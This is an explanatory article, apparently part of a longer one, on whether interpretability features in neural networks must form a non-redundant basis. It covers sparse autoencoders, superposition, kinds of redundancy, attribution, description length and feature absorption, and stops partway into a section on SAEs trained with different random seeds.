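# Whether interpretability features must form a non-redundant basis of a network's representations

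## Features, dictionaries and four kinds of redundancy

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by studying the computations inside it. They often begin by splitting the network's internal activity into features, which are variables such as "this text is about elephants" or "this sentence is a question". There are many ways to do this, and researchers disagree about what would make one correct. Some want a minimal set of features that adds up to the network's internal activity, with none that the others already supply. Others accept any variable that the network's computations use, even if its value follows from other features. Much of the disagreement is over the word "basis", which researchers borrowed from linear algebra and use loosely.

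### Directions and readouts

For each input, each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, one per neuron, called an activation vector. In a language model, a layer produces one such vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). A vector of d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space called activation space. In large language models d is in the thousands, but most of the geometry can already be seen when d is 2.

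A feature is a variable that the network supposedly represents, with a value on each input, but definitions vary. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, count any function that assigns a number to a text as a feature, whether or not a network uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require a feature to be a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered "any function of the input" but were unhappy with this definition because cat and car seemed to them like features, while "cat plus car" seemed like a mixture. Much of the demand for a non-redundant set rests on this intuition that some variables are basic and others are compounds.

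Garg and colleagues illustrate the geometry with a two-dimensional drawing that includes a cat feature and a happy feature. As a numerical example, suppose a layer has two neurons, so each activation is a point in the plane. The network represents cats by adding a multiple of the vector (1, 0), and happiness by adding a multiple of (1, 1). A text with a cat value of 2 and a happy value of 3 then has the activation 2·(1, 0) + 3·(1, 1) = (5, 3).

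Suppose a later part of the network needs the cat value. It takes the dot product of the activation vector, (5, 3), and a direction of its own, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products to get a number called the readout. This amounts to projecting the activation vector onto that direction, up to the direction's length. With the cat arrow, (1, 0), the readout is 5, which is the cat value of 2 plus 3 that leaked in from the happy feature. With (1, −1), which is at right angles to the happy arrow, the readout is 5 − 3 = 2, exactly the cat value. The direction (0, 1) gives 3, the happy value.

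So a feature can have two directions, one along which the network writes it and one along which the network reads it. Garg and colleagues call these the representation vector and the probe vector. They prove that the two can be almost perpendicular for every feature at once, while all the representation vectors point nearly the same way. This doesn't happen if both kinds of vector have length close to one, which is perhaps why many discussions use a single "feature direction". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a plain-language version with just one, in which a large projection on the "furriness" direction means that the model represents the input as strongly involving furriness.

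A circuit is a part of the network that reads some features and computes an output or another feature from them. For example, a circuit might read "cat" and "happy" and raise the probability of the word "purring". Barez and colleagues describe a circuit as a piece of the network's computational graph, with components or features as nodes and the flow of information as edges.

### More features than dimensions

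A plane has room for only two mutually perpendicular directions. Networks may need many more features than they have neurons, and according to the superposition hypothesis, they store them along directions that are not all perpendicular.

Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions when the features are rarely active. They trained small networks to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, where a feature is zero on four inputs out of five, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

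Superposition causes interference between features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits any readout into a signal (the feature's own value) and cross-talk (a contribution from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with the readout direction). It gives the example of three features that never take negative values, represented by arrows of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with value t, the three readouts are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU, a common network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings, so recovery is exact. If all three features are active with equal values, the arrows cancel and the activation vector is zero. It is also zero when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. Superposition is therefore useful only when features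 are rarely active together.

There is far more room in higher dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with d. Whether large language models use that room is less settled than people often assume. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. But Shi and colleagues point out that neurons can also respond to two features that don't overlap, if those features are perpendicular to each other and turned 45 degrees away from the neuron axes. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

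### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

If each activation vector is a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set, one can try to infer that set from many activation vectors. Such a set is called a dictionary, and a direction's weight on a given input is its coefficient. A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more directions than the space has dimensions.

The sparse autoencoder is the best-known method for finding one. Bricken and colleagues applied it to a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions. For an activation vector x, their autoencoder does the following:

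1. The encoder computes a coefficient for each unit i. It subtracts a fixed offset b from x, takes the dot product with the unit's own encoder vector eᵢ, adds a constant cᵢ and applies a ReLU: fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ). Most units come out at zero.
2. The decoder rebuilds the vector as x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ, where dᵢ is the unit's direction in the dictionary, an arrow of length one.
3. Training adjusts all these numbers to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ small. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight.

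Bricken and colleagues call the units features. "Latent" is a more careful word, because training does not establish whether a latent matches a variable that the network uses.

The penalty on the sum of the coefficients is a substitute for penalizing L0, the number of active latents on an input. Each latent's contribution to L0 jumps from 0 to 1 when it activates and is flat everywhere else, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. The sum does have a slope, but halving every coefficient and doubling the length of every direction would lower it without changing the reconstruction or L0. Fixing the length of the directions prevents this. The penalty still pushes down the coefficients of features that are clearly present. Later designs avoid this by keeping only the k largest coefficients, with k commonly between 32 and 150, or by zeroing every coefficient below a learned threshold.

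The training objective has no term for what the rest of the network does with x. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge this and use the later effects of each direction to check the result. They also deliberately chose a fairly weak method because they were concerned that a stronger one might extract features that the network itself cannot read from the activations.

### Being readable and adding up

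That concern touches on two claims that much of the literature blurs together but Garg and colleagues separate. Linear representation is the claim that there are vectors aᵢ such that, on every input, the activation vector x equals Σ zᵢaᵢ, where zᵢ is the value of feature i. Linear accessibility is the claim that each value can be read by projection, meaning there are vectors bᵢ such that bᵢ · x is within a small error of zᵢ.

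Features that sum to the activation vector are not always linearly readable, although Elhage and colleagues treated the two properties as one in their 2022 paper. They defined a linear representation as a sum of feature directions, each scaled by its feature's value, and listed as a benefit that it makes features "linearly accessible". Suppose two features each have the value 0 or 1 and are stored in a single number as h = f₁ − f₂. The sum is exact, yet Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout captures only half the variance of either feature, no matter how rarely the two are active. A decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly when they are rarely active. Garg and colleagues prove that this gap between linear and nonlinear decoders is general. With m features of which at most k are active at once, a suitable nonlinear decoder needs an activation vector whose width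 grows roughly in proportion to k, while a linear decoder needs one whose width grows nearly as k². They leave for further work the reverse case, in which features can be read linearly although the activation vector is not their sum.

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, later conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that its definition had also mixed up the idea that features are one-dimensional with the idea that they combine by addition and scale with intensity. He mentioned near-linear readability as a possible extra criterion, but was unsure whether it belonged in the definition.

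The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq has set out the assumptions that people in the field tend to make about a network's features as a list of three:

1. Features are scalars. The value of a feature on an input is one number.
2. Features are linearly readable. Projecting the activation vector on a direction that belongs to the feature gives approximately that number.
3. Features form a dictionary. The activation vector equals the sum of all the features that the layer represents, each direction multiplied by that feature's own value.

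Bushnaq argues that the third, the dictionary assumption, does not follow from the first two, though many people assume it does. Readability concerns one feature at a time, whereas the dictionary assumption concerns the whole list of features. As a counterexample, Bushnaq imagines a network in which some circuits read animals and others read the attributes that make up those animals.

The evidence for linear features mostly bears on the second assumption. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak hypothesis, that some concepts have a linear direction, from a strong one, which adds that the activation vector is the sum of all the features. They support the weak hypothesis with successful linear probes (simple readouts fitted to a named concept) and the fact that adding a direction to the activations can steer a model's behaviour. Neither tests the sum. A sparse autoencoder does test whether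 a sum can reconstruct the activations, but the sum uses the autoencoder's own latents and coefficients. Even if the reconstruction error is small, the network's circuits may not use those coefficients.

### Why an overcomplete dictionary is never a basis

In linear algebra, a basis of a space is a set of vectors that span the space and are linearly independent. Spanning means that every point is a weighted sum of the vectors, and linear independence means that none of the vectors is a weighted sum of the others. Every point can therefore be written as a weighted sum of the basis vectors in exactly one way, and every basis of a d-dimensional space has exactly d members.

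An overcomplete dictionary has more than d directions, so at least one of them is a weighted sum of others, and the coefficients are no longer unique. Bricken and colleagues' phrase "overcomplete linear basis" is therefore, strictly, a contradiction. The dictionary they study most closely has 4,096 directions in a space of 512 dimensions, where a basis would have exactly 512.

Researchers who want features to form a "basis" must therefore mean something weaker. They could mean that each activation vector has only one *sparse* description. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for this in terms of coherence, the largest overlap (absolute cosine) between any two directions in the dictionary. If the coherence is below 1/(2K − 1), there is only one way to write a vector as a sum of at most K directions. For K = 10 the limit is 1/19, so every pair of directions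 must be within about three degrees of perpendicular. This condition is demanding, and Barez and colleagues think that high coherence is probably unavoidable in the activations of large language models. Even where the result applies, it does not rule out a different dictionary that describes the same activation vectors equally well.

### Four kinds of redundancy

"Redundant" can mean at least four things here, and a set of features can be redundant in one sense without being redundant in all the others.

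| Kind | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear dependence | One direction is a weighted sum of other directions | (1, 1) = (1, 0) + (0, 1) |
| Near-duplicate directions | Two directions are almost parallel and their features are active on almost the same inputs | Two latents, a degree apart, that are both active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge |
| Two groups that rebuild the same vector | Each group of features, with its own values, adds up to the whole activation vector | (5, 3) = 5·(1, 0) + 3·(0, 1), and also (5, 3) = 4·(1, 1) + 1·(1, −1) |
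| Parent and child | One feature is active whenever a more specific one is | "Starts with S" is active whenever "the word *short*" is |

Every overcomplete dictionary is linearly dependent. This alone does little harm. The pentagon of five features in a plane, for example, is linearly dependent but still useful as long as few of the features are active together.

Near-duplicates are a separate kind of redundancy, because a basis can contain them. Two vectors one degree apart are linearly independent, so every point in their plane has exactly one set of coefficients in terms of them. They look redundant because they seem to mean the same thing. To find such pairs in a sparse autoencoder, Barez and colleagues suggest computing the cosine between every two directions and checking which latents are active together. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) defines non-redundancy as one latent per concept,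 which rules out near-duplicates but not linear dependence.

A search for near-duplicates would miss two groups of features that rebuild the same vector. No two of the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1) are closer than 45 degrees, and each pair in the table is a basis of the plane. But adding all four features together, with the values they already have, gives (10, 6), which is twice the activation vector. This is the redundancy in Bushnaq's case of animals and attributes, and it is the kind that conflicts most directly with the dictionary assumption.

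When one feature is the parent of another, the redundancy is in their values, and their directions can be anything. "Starts with S" and "the word *short*" could be perpendicular directions in the same basis, and the first would still be active whenever the second is. The reverse doesn't hold, since plenty of other words start with S. A sparsity penalty still applies to both coefficients, which causes a fault in trained dictionaries that researchers call absorption.

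## Why researchers ask for a non-redundant set of features

A dictionary can be redundant in all four ways and still rebuild every activation vector, so the reasons to avoid redundancy must come from how researchers use the features. They want to divide credit for an output among the features, give each feature a single meaning, and keep the description short. Each aim rules out a slightly different kind of redundancy, and none requires a basis in the strict sense.

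### Sharing out the credit

Attribution means working out how much each feature contributed to something the network did. In the simplest case, a circuit reads x along a direction w, and the readout w · x splits into one term per dictionary direction. Each term is that direction's coefficient times its dot product with w. Because the terms add up to the readout, each can serve as one feature's contribution.

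A circuit that reads the activation vector (5, 3) along (2, 1) gets 13. Features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the values 5 and 3, so their credits for this readout are 10 and 3. Features with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the values 4 and 1, so their credits are 12 and 1. Each pair's credits add up to 13, so crediting all four features gives a total of 26, twice the readout.

Duplicates can also hide a concept by splitting its credit. Suppose two latents have the same direction d, the activation vector contains 6 units of d, and w · d is 2, so the latents share a credit of 12. Coefficients of 6 and 0 rebuild the vector, but so do 3 and 3, or 1 and 5, and the credits are then 12 and 0, 6 and 6, or 2 and 10. The coefficients always sum to 6, so the usual sparsity penalty is the same for all of these splits, and accidents of training determine which one occurs. The credits still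 add up to 12, but with ten copies and an even split, each copy gets 1.2 and ranks below an unrelated feature with a credit of 3.

Removing features one at a time doesn't solve this. Suppose the circuit outputs 12 whenever its readout passes a threshold, and either of two copies is enough to pass it. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, but removing both takes the output to zero. *MinShap* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for redundant features, defines a latent's contribution relative to a set of latents already present, as the average output with the latent added minus the average output without it. In the example, the second copy adds 12 if nothing else is present and 0 if the first copy is. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a piece's contribution over every order of adding the pieces, gives each copy 6. This division is fair, but it is a convention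 that the network's computation does not single out.

These examples give a good reason not to add overlapping features in one sum, but they aren't evidence that the network has no overlapping features. A researcher could correctly split the same readout of 13 into 10 and 3, and also into 12 and 1, as long as nobody adds the two splits together. Requiring all the features in the layer to be parts of one sum that equals 13 already presupposes the dictionary assumption.

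Credit can also be unstable for reasons unrelated to duplicates. Researchers trace circuits with attribution graphs, which record how strongly each feature at one layer affects the encoder score of each feature at the next. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) studied SAEs that keep only the k latents with the highest scores. On five public pairs of SAEs from adjacent layers, setting one active latent to zero changed the next SAE's selection in 74% to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the latents that entered or left it accounted for 73% to 84% of the change in the coefficients, measured by squared size. Ordinary graphs leave out this effect because they are computed with the selection held fixed.

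A cutoff could do this even in a dictionary with no duplicates. Li built a corrected graph that applies the selection rule again after the intervention. On one pair of SAEs for the small language model Pythia-70M, it cut the median error in the predicted coefficients from 74% of the true change to 12%. But when Li wrote the corrected coefficients back into the model, they predicted its choice of verb form less accurately than the uncorrected ones had.

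### One feature for each concept

Researchers ask for a one-to-one match between features and concepts because they want readable explanations. Riteng Zhang and Xiaoqian Wang of Purdue University develop this demand systematically in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. They criticize researchers for accumulating many tests for SAEs, such as reconstruction error and the share of latents that are never active, without first saying what a set of features is for. They think latents should form an "atomic interpretable unit basis", meaning a set of coordinates in which it makes sense to credit an output to individual units.

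Zhang and Wang start with a set of concepts to explain and a set of units that can receive credit. A language model's input words make poor units. If an explanation credits the word "Socrates" in a syllogism, it is unclear whether what mattered was the name itself, the fact that it is a person's name, its role as the subject of a premise, or just the capital letter. Neurons are also poor units, because many concepts can share one neuron. SAE latents look more promising because training can, in principle, fit them to the concepts. Zhang and Wang derive four criteria by asking what a good mapping would look like from units to concepts and from concepts to units.

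| Criterion | Condition on the mapping | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | Units to concepts is injective: no two units go to the same concept | Two latents for one concept |
| Completeness | Units to concepts is surjective: every concept has a unit | A concept with no latent |
| Monosemanticity | Concepts to units is injective: no two concepts go to the same unit | One latent that mixes unrelated concepts |
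| No dead units | Concepts to units is surjective: every unit has a concept | Latents that are never active |

If every unit mapped to exactly one concept, non-redundancy and completeness would make the match one-to-one, and the other two criteria would follow. Those two are separate requirements only because a trained latent can stand for several concepts or for none. A fifth criterion, per-input sparsity, is independent of the mapping and requires that only a few latents be active on any input, because a person can't use an explanation with a thousand terms even if each term is clear.

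The four mapping criteria can all hold only if there are exactly as many latents as concepts. If there are too few latents, some concepts are missing or some latents mix concepts, and if there are too many, some latents are dead or duplicate others. Nobody knows the right number for a real language model. Zhang and Wang think one could infer a model's concepts from an SAE only if its size were close to the true number and people could check its features at that level of detail.

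The list of concepts also depends on how finely someone divides them. In one SAE that Zhang and Wang examined, one latent is active on "they" and another on "he" and "she", and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.76. These latents are duplicates if the concept is "third-person pronoun", but not if singular and plural count as two concepts. Similarly, a list that includes both "animal" and "bird" allows a latent for each, even though every bird is an animal.

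The criterion therefore allows linear dependence. If (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and their sum, (1, 1, 1), represent four different concepts, the set is non-redundant in Zhang and Wang's sense. Their geometric test, which flags two directions if their cosine is at least 0.7, would not flag any pair here either, because the cosine between (1, 1, 1) and each of the others is 0.58.

### How redundant trained dictionaries are

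Zhang and Wang measured more than 600 SAEs on small language models with 70 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They trained 162 of the SAEs and took the rest from public collections. The SAEs had about 4,000 to 131,000 latents and came in seven designs.

An average over all latents would mostly reflect latents that contribute very little, so Zhang and Wang ranked latents by dominance. A latent's dominance on an input is its coefficient's share of the sum of all the coefficients. If three latents are active with coefficients 6, 3 and 1, their dominances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Zhang and Wang averaged each latent's dominance over many inputs, then split each SAE's ranked latents into four equal groups. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active latents supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an average input, and in some SAEs they supplied more than 30%.

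To test whether a latent has one clear meaning, the researchers had a language model write a short explanation of it from 20 texts on which it was strongly active. A judge, also a language model, then saw the explanation and three other texts, and ranked the texts by how strongly it expected the latent to respond to them. Random guessing would give the right order one time in six. The judge got the order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents, compared with 64.1% for the rest.

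That is a gap of 2.3 percentage points, and its direction is more certain than its size. It appeared in 65% of the SAEs and was statistically significant in five of the seven designs. Zhang and Wang also found it in SAEs trained on artificial data whose true concepts they knew, so they needed no judge. When they swapped the models that wrote and judged the explanations on six SAEs, the average gap ranged from 3 to 19 points but never changed sign. The pattern is less consistent on larger models. The dominant quarter did worse in 75% of the SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, but in only 42% to 50% of those for three Qwen3 models, which is no more often than chance.

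The redundancy result is stronger. In the median SAE, a latent in the most dominant quarter belonged to 1.64 times as many redundant pairs as the average active latent, and this ratio was above 1 in 71.5% of the SAEs. Zhang and Wang counted a pair as redundant if the cosine between its decoder directions, the directions that latents write with, was at least 0.7. They ignored the encoder vectors, which decide when a latent is active, because training already discourages two latents with the same encoder vector. Such latents are always active together, so a single latent with the sum of their directions would produce the same output at a lower sparsity penalty. Training doesn't discourage two latents in this way if they have the same decoder direction but are active at different times.

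Two latents with a high cosine similarity may not be duplicates. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that the cosine similarity between two latents' directions places no limit on how often they are active together. Some SAEs with perfect reconstruction have two latents with identical directions that are never active on the same input, while others have two perpendicular latents that are always active together. The paper also defines a measure of effect similarity, which compares, input by input, how removing each latent changes the network's output. If the output depends linearly on the activation vector, this similarity cannot exceed the similarity of the latents' activation patterns.

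Zhang and Wang's own data show the same gap between direction and use. Among the pairs that their cosine test flagged:

- in 30%, each latent was active on at least 80% of the other's positions, as one would expect of plain duplicates;
- in 22%, the latents were active at almost entirely separate positions;
- in 15%, the positions of one latent fell mostly within those of the other;
- the remaining third overlapped in part.

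Only the first group clearly raises the attribution problem of how to split credit on a single input. In the separated pairs, only one of the two is active at a time, so they spread the credit for one concept across different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. For example, a dictionary might have one latent for colour in one kind of sentence and another for colour in a different kind, but none for colour in general.

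Zhang and Wang give a real case from an SAE with 65,536 latents on the model Pythia-160M. One latent is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In the test texts, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. Zhang and Wang then added each latent's direction to the model's activations after 18 phrases such as "His ultimate", where neither latent was naturally active. Both directions made "aim" more likely as the next word, by similar amounts on the same phrases.

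Zhang and Wang's intervention tests what each latent's direction would do in the same place, and by this test the two latents do the same thing. Suvorikova and colleagues instead measure what each latent does where it is active. Because the two are so rarely active together, they would be almost unrelated by this measure, with a similarity of at most about 0.05 if all activations were equally strong and the later layers roughly linear.

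Ordinary training does little to prevent such splits. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial case in which a randomly built dictionary of 1,000 latents achieves a lower combined error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two latents. They report that in GPT-2 small, at least ten latents split one yes-or-no variable about word position, each active on a small group of prompts with no evident meaning.

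One remedy is to penalize splitting directly. Suppose a latent has the coefficient 3 on each of four inputs. Splitting it into two latents that cover two inputs each leaves the sum of the coefficients at 12, so the usual penalty does not change. But if the penalty on each latent is the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients, the total is 6 for the single latent and about 8.5 for the two halves. *C²R* (2026) uses this inequality to motivate a training penalty on splitting and absorption. The inequality holds for any two latents, whatever they mean, so a penalty of this form would also push "they" and "he or she" together.

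### What non-redundancy does not establish

A non-redundant set of features may still be the wrong set. Zhang and Wang call their criteria "necessary rather than sufficient for causal use", because causal use also depends on whether and how later layers use the features. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue more broadly that when researchers attribute a behaviour to an SAE latent, they assume that the SAE has recovered the network's own features, that these cannot be broken down further, that each stands for one concept, and that none is missing. A good score for clarity of meaning does not show that these assumptions hold. Lin and Liu examined ten well-known interpretability papers and judged that eight, wholly or in part, offered such scores in place of a stated assumption. They chose the papers deliberately, so the count is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

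The evidence so far on whether non-redundancy helps in practice is not encouraging. If duplicates act as backup copies, switching off a latent should work better in an SAE with fewer of them. Zhang and Wang checked this with two existing tests. One switches off the latents for a category and checks that the model loses only that category. The other swaps latents between two entities to change a single attribute. Success on the tests correlated strongly with reconstruction quality (0.77 and 0.97). In the largest dictionaries, its correlations with a combined score for non-redundancy and clarity of meaning were only 0.23 and −0.19, and the second was not statistically significant. Zhang and Wang's explanation is that an SAE has to capture a concept before anyone can intervene on it, and that this masks all other effects in small dictionaries. That may be right, but the benefit of non-redundancy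 for interventions is still mostly a prediction.

### The shortest description

One argument for a non-redundant set of features is that it gives a shorter description of a network's activations. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) imagine sending activation vectors to a friend, who has to rebuild them to within a fixed error. The friend needs the dictionary once, and then a list of active latents and their coefficients for each vector. The paper proposes choosing the SAE that makes this message shortest, following the minimum description length principle, a version of Occam's razor.

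If a dictionary has D latents, of which L0 are active, and each coefficient takes B bits, the message for one vector takes at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits,

where log₂ D is the cost of saying which latent is active. For an SAE on GPT-2 small with 65 active latents out of 25,000 and 7 bits per coefficient, this comes to 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 neuron values directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. At the opposite extreme, every possible text of 128 tokens would have its own dictionary entry, and only one entry would ever be active. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this, but that figure multiplies 7 by log₂ D where their formula adds the two. The formula gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the SAE needs. The SAE has one unfair advantage in these comparisons, because it loses 7% of the variance in the activations and the other two codes lose nothing.

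The formula penalises redundancy. Adding a copy of every latent would double D and add one bit per active latent, or 65 bits per vector, with no benefit. Doubling the dictionary with useful new latents reduces the total number of bits only if it brings the number of active latents down from 65 to 62 or fewer. A pure sparsity target has no penalty for dictionary size, so it favours ever larger dictionaries until a single latent is active on each input.

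Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits, using SAEs of different sizes with the same reconstruction error. The sparsest SAEs had latents that looked like whole digits copied from the data, and the least sparse had latents that looked like small fragments. The SAE that gave the shortest description was between these extremes, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This is what one would hope for, but it comes from a single small dataset, and "looks like a stroke" is a human judgement.

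A short code can still be unreadable, as a compressed file is, so Ayonrinde and colleagues also require what they call independent additivity: a person must be able to understand each feature separately, and the explanation of several features together must be the sum of their separate explanations. Without this requirement, a reader of a 25,000-latent dictionary might have to consider more than 300 million pairs. Attribution relies on the same additive picture, but here it is a condition on explanations, and the network itself may not combine its features this way. Two different dictionaries could also be equally short, unless further conditions make the smallest one unique.

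The dictionary with the shortest code need not be linearly independent, either. Suppose two features, A and B, are each active on 10% of inputs, with directions v_A and v_B. A dictionary can contain just these two directions, or it can add a third latent with direction v_A + v_B for inputs where both features are active, leaving the first two for inputs where only one is. The larger dictionary always has a lower L0, but whether its code is shorter depends on how often A and B occur together. If they are independent, they coincide on 1% of inputs, and the code takes about 0.94 bits per input with two latents and 0.95 with three. If they coincide on 8% of inputs, the code still takes 0.94 bits with two latents but only 0.69 with three, even though the third direction is the sum of the other two.

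Minimizing description length can also favour keeping a parent feature alongside its child. Suppose 20% of inputs mention an animal and 5% mention a bird. An SAE that minimizes L0 would use one latent for birds and another for all other animals, so that the two are never active together. This takes about 0.90 bits per input. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that it always takes fewer bits to send "animal" first, and "bird" only if the input mentions an animal, which here takes about 0.88 bits. The difference is small, but the shorter code keeps "animal" active on every bird, which a sparsity penalty discourages.

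## Why trained sparse dictionaries disagree with one another

Minimizing L0 and minimizing description length can favour different dictionaries, so the trained dictionary depends partly on the researcher's choice of objective. This would matter little if a network had one definitive set of features and every reasonable method came close to it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call such a set canonical and require it to be unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature in it can be split into smaller parts. They tested completeness and atomicity by comparing SAEs of different sizes. Other researchers have tested uniqueness by training the same SAE from different random starting weights.

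### Stitching a large dictionary into a small one

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. A larger SAE might only divide the same information more finely, or it might contain information that the smaller one lacks. To tell these apart, they "stitched" latents from one SAE into the other:

1. Take one latent from the larger SAE and add its contribution (its coefficient times its direction) to the smaller SAE's reconstruction.
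2. Measure the reconstruction error again. If it falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the combined sum now counts it twice.
3. Where the information is already there, remove the similar latents from the smaller SAE and put the larger SAE's versions in their place.

Trying every combination would take too long, so the researchers sorted the larger SAE's latents by cosine similarity. In GPT-2, latents whose closest match in the smaller SAE had a cosine below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and the others tended to increase it. The best cutoff for two public SAEs on Gemma 2 2B was 0.4, so the 0.7 cutoff is a rule of thumb.

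A small dictionary can disagree with a larger one because it is incomplete. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close match among the 768 latents of the smallest, and adding them to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One of these latents is active on the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to the nearest latent in the smaller SAE is only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher on inputs where this latent is active than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's error is only 0.29 higher. Error was still falling at 98,304 latents, so the experiments don't establish a size at which a dictionary would be complete.

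### A dictionary of dictionary directions

Some latents in the larger SAEs closely matched several latents in a smaller one, as if training had merged them. To investigate this, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. They trained it to reconstruct each direction from about four of its own 2,304 directions, called meta-latents.

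The direction of a latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. As a check, a language model read descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and tried to pick that latent's description out of five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. A latent in a large SAE can therefore be partly a sum of latents in a small one.

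The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein direction may well contain something specific to Einstein that "German" and "scientist" don't capture. The experiment shows that the latents have common parts, so they are not atomic. It doesn't show whether the network's later layers read the Einstein direction, its parts or both.

### Feature splitting and feature absorption

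In feature splitting, one latent in a small SAE becomes several more specific latents in a larger one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one latent for tokens starting with a capital "L" and another for tokens starting with a small "l". They don't consider this a serious problem, because a researcher can easily find both latents and use them together.

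Feature absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a general latent stays inactive on some inputs where its feature is present, because a more specific latent has taken over its contribution. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "the word *short*". Suppose p and c are perpendicular unit vectors and each feature has the value 1 when present. The activation vector is p for most words starting with S, and p + c for "short".

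| Dictionary | Other words with S (x = p) | "short" (x = p + c) |
|---|---|---|
| p and c | One latent with coefficient 1; L0 = 1 | Two latents with coefficient 1 each; L0 = 2 |
| p and the merged direction (p + c)/√2 | One latent with coefficient 1; L0 = 1 | One latent with coefficient √2 ≈ 1.41; L0 = 1 |

Both dictionaries have two directions and reconstruct every vector exactly, but the merged one is sparser. If 25% of inputs contain the parent feature and 5% contain both the parent and the child, merging lowers the average L0 from 0.30 to 0.25. The sum of the coefficients, which training usually penalizes, falls from 0.30 to about 0.27. An encoder can easily switch off the parent latent on "short", because the encoder vector p − c gives a readout of 1 when x = p and 0 when x = p + c.

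The network still has the parent feature. A later circuit that reads along p gets 1 on "short", as it does on every other word that starts with S. The sparsity penalty has removed the parent from the dictionary's description of this input, although a circuit may be using it there. Judged by non-redundancy, the removal looks like an improvement, because "the word is *short*" already implies "starts with S".

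Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in an SAE with four latents, trained on artificial data with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, training recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only with another (the parent), training produced the merged direction, and the parent latent was inactive whenever the child was present.

They found the same pattern in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. One latent picks out words starting with S fairly well, but it is inactive on "short", where a latent for that word is active instead. The second latent's direction overlaps with "starts with S" about a fifth as much as the main latent's does, but its coefficient on "short" is about five times as large, so it contributes a similar amount. When the researchers prompted the model to name the first letter of "short",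 removing the "short" latent reduced its preference for S far more than removing any other latent did. Once they took the "starts with S" component out of that latent's direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the parent feature on an input where the parent latent was inactive.

Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The study covers only first letters, for which the correct answer is easy to check, but similar gaps occur beyond spelling. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling those on which a latent is active, then checked whether the latent was active on them too. Of 1,347 latents whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 for accuracy, 82 were active on no more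 than half of the new texts. The average share of new texts on which latents were active also fell as dictionaries grew wider, in all seven designs they compared. Absorption is one possible cause, but the test doesn't identify the cause in each case.

### The same data with a different random seed

Researchers choose an SAE's size and sparsity, so they might accept that these affect the result, but the random seed, which sets the starting weights, should not. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the seed.

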